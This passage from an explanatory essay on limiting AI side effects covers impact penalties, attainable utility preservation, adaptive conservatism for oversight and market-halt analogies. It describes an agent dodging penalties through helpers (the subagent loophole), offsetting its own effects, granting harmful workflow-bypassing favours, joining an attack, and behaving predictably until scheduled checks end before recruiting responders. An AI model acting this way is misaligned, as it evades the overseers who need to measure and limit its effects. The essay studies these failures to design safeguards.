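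One reader objected that restraining people is itself a large effect, so an agent penalized for their reactions might avoid influencing them. This is right if the penalty counts the restraint, but a penalty based only on crates would still reward closing the footpath, because closing it lowers the total from 182 to 100. The post's author replied that it was unclear how to count restraint without creating a strong incentive to offset, meaning to undo the consequences of the agent's own success. For example, an agent that had saved a town from an asteroid might have a reason to cancel out whatever the survivors did next.

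The timing of the comparison also matters. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so that the agent isn't penalized repeatedly for one action. Krakovna and colleagues describe how such a baseline can miss delayed effects. In their example, an agent opens the door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the agent did nothing more, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Even if the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, it gains nothing by closing the door afterwards. Similarly, an agent that has posted a rumour about a bank would have no reason to post a correction.

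### Helpers and overseers

Attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner proposed in 2018 and later developed with colleagues, penalises changes in what the agent could achieve instead of changes in the world. The designers choose a set of other goals. Write Qᵢ(a) for the best score the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a, and a₀ for doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

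|Q₁(a) − Q₁(a₀)| + |Q₂(a) − Q₂(a₀)| + …

with one term for each goal. Taking control of a power station would help with almost any goal, so it would incur a large penalty.

But suppose the agent could already score 100 on one of these goals if it tried, and it builds a helper that will score 99 by pursuing that goal. The agent's own best score is still about 100, so its penalty is almost zero, even though the helper is now actually pursuing the goal. AI safety researchers call this the subagent loophole. A strategic responder serves as such a helper without the agent having to build it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the related point that both this penalty and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, not other people's.

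Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the agent's possible scores with the judgements of several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. They also adjust the weight w on the penalty after every action:

new w = w + η × (ℓ − α).

Here ℓ is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of bad outcomes the designers will tolerate, and η sets how fast w adjusts. If α is 1 per cent, it takes 99 good outcomes to cancel the increase in w from one bad outcome. When w is high enough, the agent always falls back on a cautious default.

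Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes is at most α, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the actual rates came close to the targets. The guarantee is unusually relevant to strategic responders because it doesn't require knowing their goals. But it assumes that the default is safe and that somebody can observe the harm after each action, so it wouldn't cover reactions that take weeks to build up. It also limits the average frequency of harm but not the severity of a single case. Over 10,000 days, a target of 1 per cent allows about 100 bad days, and the stallholders might order 10,000 extra crates on each of them.

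In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) make an agent take account of what others want by adding other agents' expected rewards to its own, with a "caring coefficient" for each. In their simulated workshop, several agents need the only key to a factory. Suppose an agent earns 10 if it finishes its task and keeps the key, or 8 if it takes the time to return the key, and that returning it is worth 5 to the others. A selfish agent keeps the key, but an agent that cares equally about everyone returns it, because 8 + 5 is more than 10.

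The method needs a probability distribution over the others' values and assumes that they follow fixed plans. Strategic responders undermine both assumptions. The result also depends on whose values the designers include. If they include sellers but not their customers, a considerate agent has an extra reason to organise a cartel. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* gives those affected a stronger position by first ruling out actions that are unacceptable to them. The agent then chooses among the remaining actions to pursue its own objective.

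There is some evidence from language models that such penalties reduce harm but also reduce cooperation. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents ask one another for favours that bypass the intended workflow, and some of the favours damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for harming that team cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5 per cent instead of 77.5, so part of the improvement came from cooperating less. When agents instead learned from an automatic check about errors their earlier changes had caused, they seemed able to keep helping in safer ways.

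### Changing the responders' situation

In the stallholders' model, if the wholesaler doubles the cost of changing an order, both the direct push and s fall by half. At s = 0.11, the direct push falls from 100 crates to 50, and s falls to 0.055. The total is then 50/(1 − 0.495), or about 99 crates instead of 10,000. A modest change in incentives can therefore reduce the total much more than a large cut in the agent's budget, since halving the budget would still leave 5,000 crates. However, the higher cost would also make the stallholders respond less to a real heatwave.

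Better outside options are less effective here because they limit how much people will do to satisfy the agent, as in the bound on performative power, but not how much people then do in response to one another. If a rival forecaster halved the agent's direct influence, the total at s = 0.11 would still be 5,000. Competition also protects the stallholders only if the two forecasters don't collude.

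A direct limit on each responder is more reliable. If the wholesaler refuses to change any order by more than 50 crates, ten stallholders can't change the total by more than 500, whatever they want and whatever the agent promises them. This is still a worst-case bound, but the rule makes it tight enough to use. Someone still has to enforce the rule, including on stallholders who would like to buy elsewhere.

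Stock exchanges impose such a limit temporarily when they halt trading after a large fall, which gives people time to find out whether the news is true and what others intend to do. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading in a major US futures contract paused automatically for five seconds, and US regulators later reported that its price stabilised when trading resumed. But the pause covered only that market, and some individual shares traded for as little as a cent in the following minutes.

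In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. On two of the first four trading days, prices fell to the second threshold within minutes of reopening, and the authorities then suspended the rule. US exchanges halted all share trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On one of those days, the S&P 500 still closed 12 per cent down.

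None of these cases shows what would have happened without a halt, and in March 2020 investors had good reasons to sell. But the Chinese case suggests how a halt can backfire. Investors who expect the market to close have a reason to sell before it does, which economists call the magnet effect. The bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model avoids this problem because depositors who wait are sure to get more than those who withdraw. A shareholder who can't sell has no such assurance, so a halt may prevent a panic or hasten one, depending on what people expect afterwards.

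Halts also miss small shocks. The false tweet of April 2013 moved the S&P 500 by less than 1 per cent, while a market-wide halt in the US now requires a fall of 7 per cent.

The table compares what each approach would guarantee about the agent with 100 to spend.

| Approach | Limit on the total change | If s rises from 0.05 to 0.11 | What engineers must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 10,000 | Still holds | Who can react, and the most each can do |
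| Rational verification with s = 0.05 | About 182 | Fails, since the total reaches 10,000 | The responders' goals and how they affect one another |
| Penalty for the agent's effects | No fixed limit | Depends on what the penalty counts and how well the agent predicts | A baseline, and which reactions to count |
| Enforced limit of 50 crates each | 500 | Still holds | Who can react, and whether anyone can evade the limit |

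### How often to measure again

Engineers who rely on a measured value of s need to know how long it will stay accurate enough. Suppose they measure 0.05, with a possible error of 0.01, so the true value could be as high as 0.06. The total stays below 500 as long as s is below about 0.089, which leaves a margin of 0.029. If s can rise by at most 0.005 a week, they must measure it again within five weeks. If it can rise by at most 0.001 a week, they can wait about 28 weeks.

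This calculation works only if s changes gradually. A new footpath can raise s in a day, and an update to software shared by several stalls can raise it in minutes. Engineers would then need to measure s again after every such event, before the agent acts. They would also need to know about the event, which is unlikely if it happens inside another company.

Watching the effect itself may be easier. If the stallholders revise their orders once a week, the total change develops as follows.

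| Week | Total change at s = 0.05 | Total change at s = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 145 | 199 |
| 3 | 165 | 297 |
| 5 | 178 | 490 |
| 6 | 180 | 585 |

The difference is clear by the second week, and the operators have until the fifth week to withdraw the push. If they withdraw it in the fifth week, the total never reaches 500, but it falls by only 1 per cent a week, so it takes more than a year to halve.

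How long the operators have depends on how often the responders revise their decisions. If AI systems placed the orders and revised them every minute, the operators would have five minutes. Most of the message board's active agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within a day, so a weekly check could have come too late.

A fixed schedule is also weak if the agent can raise s itself, because an agent that knows the engineers measure every five weeks could behave predictably until they finish, then begin to recruit. Random checks would make this harder, but an agent that could change s within a few minutes might still succeed between checks. The operators would then need a limit that doesn't depend on s, such as the wholesaler's 50 crates per stall.
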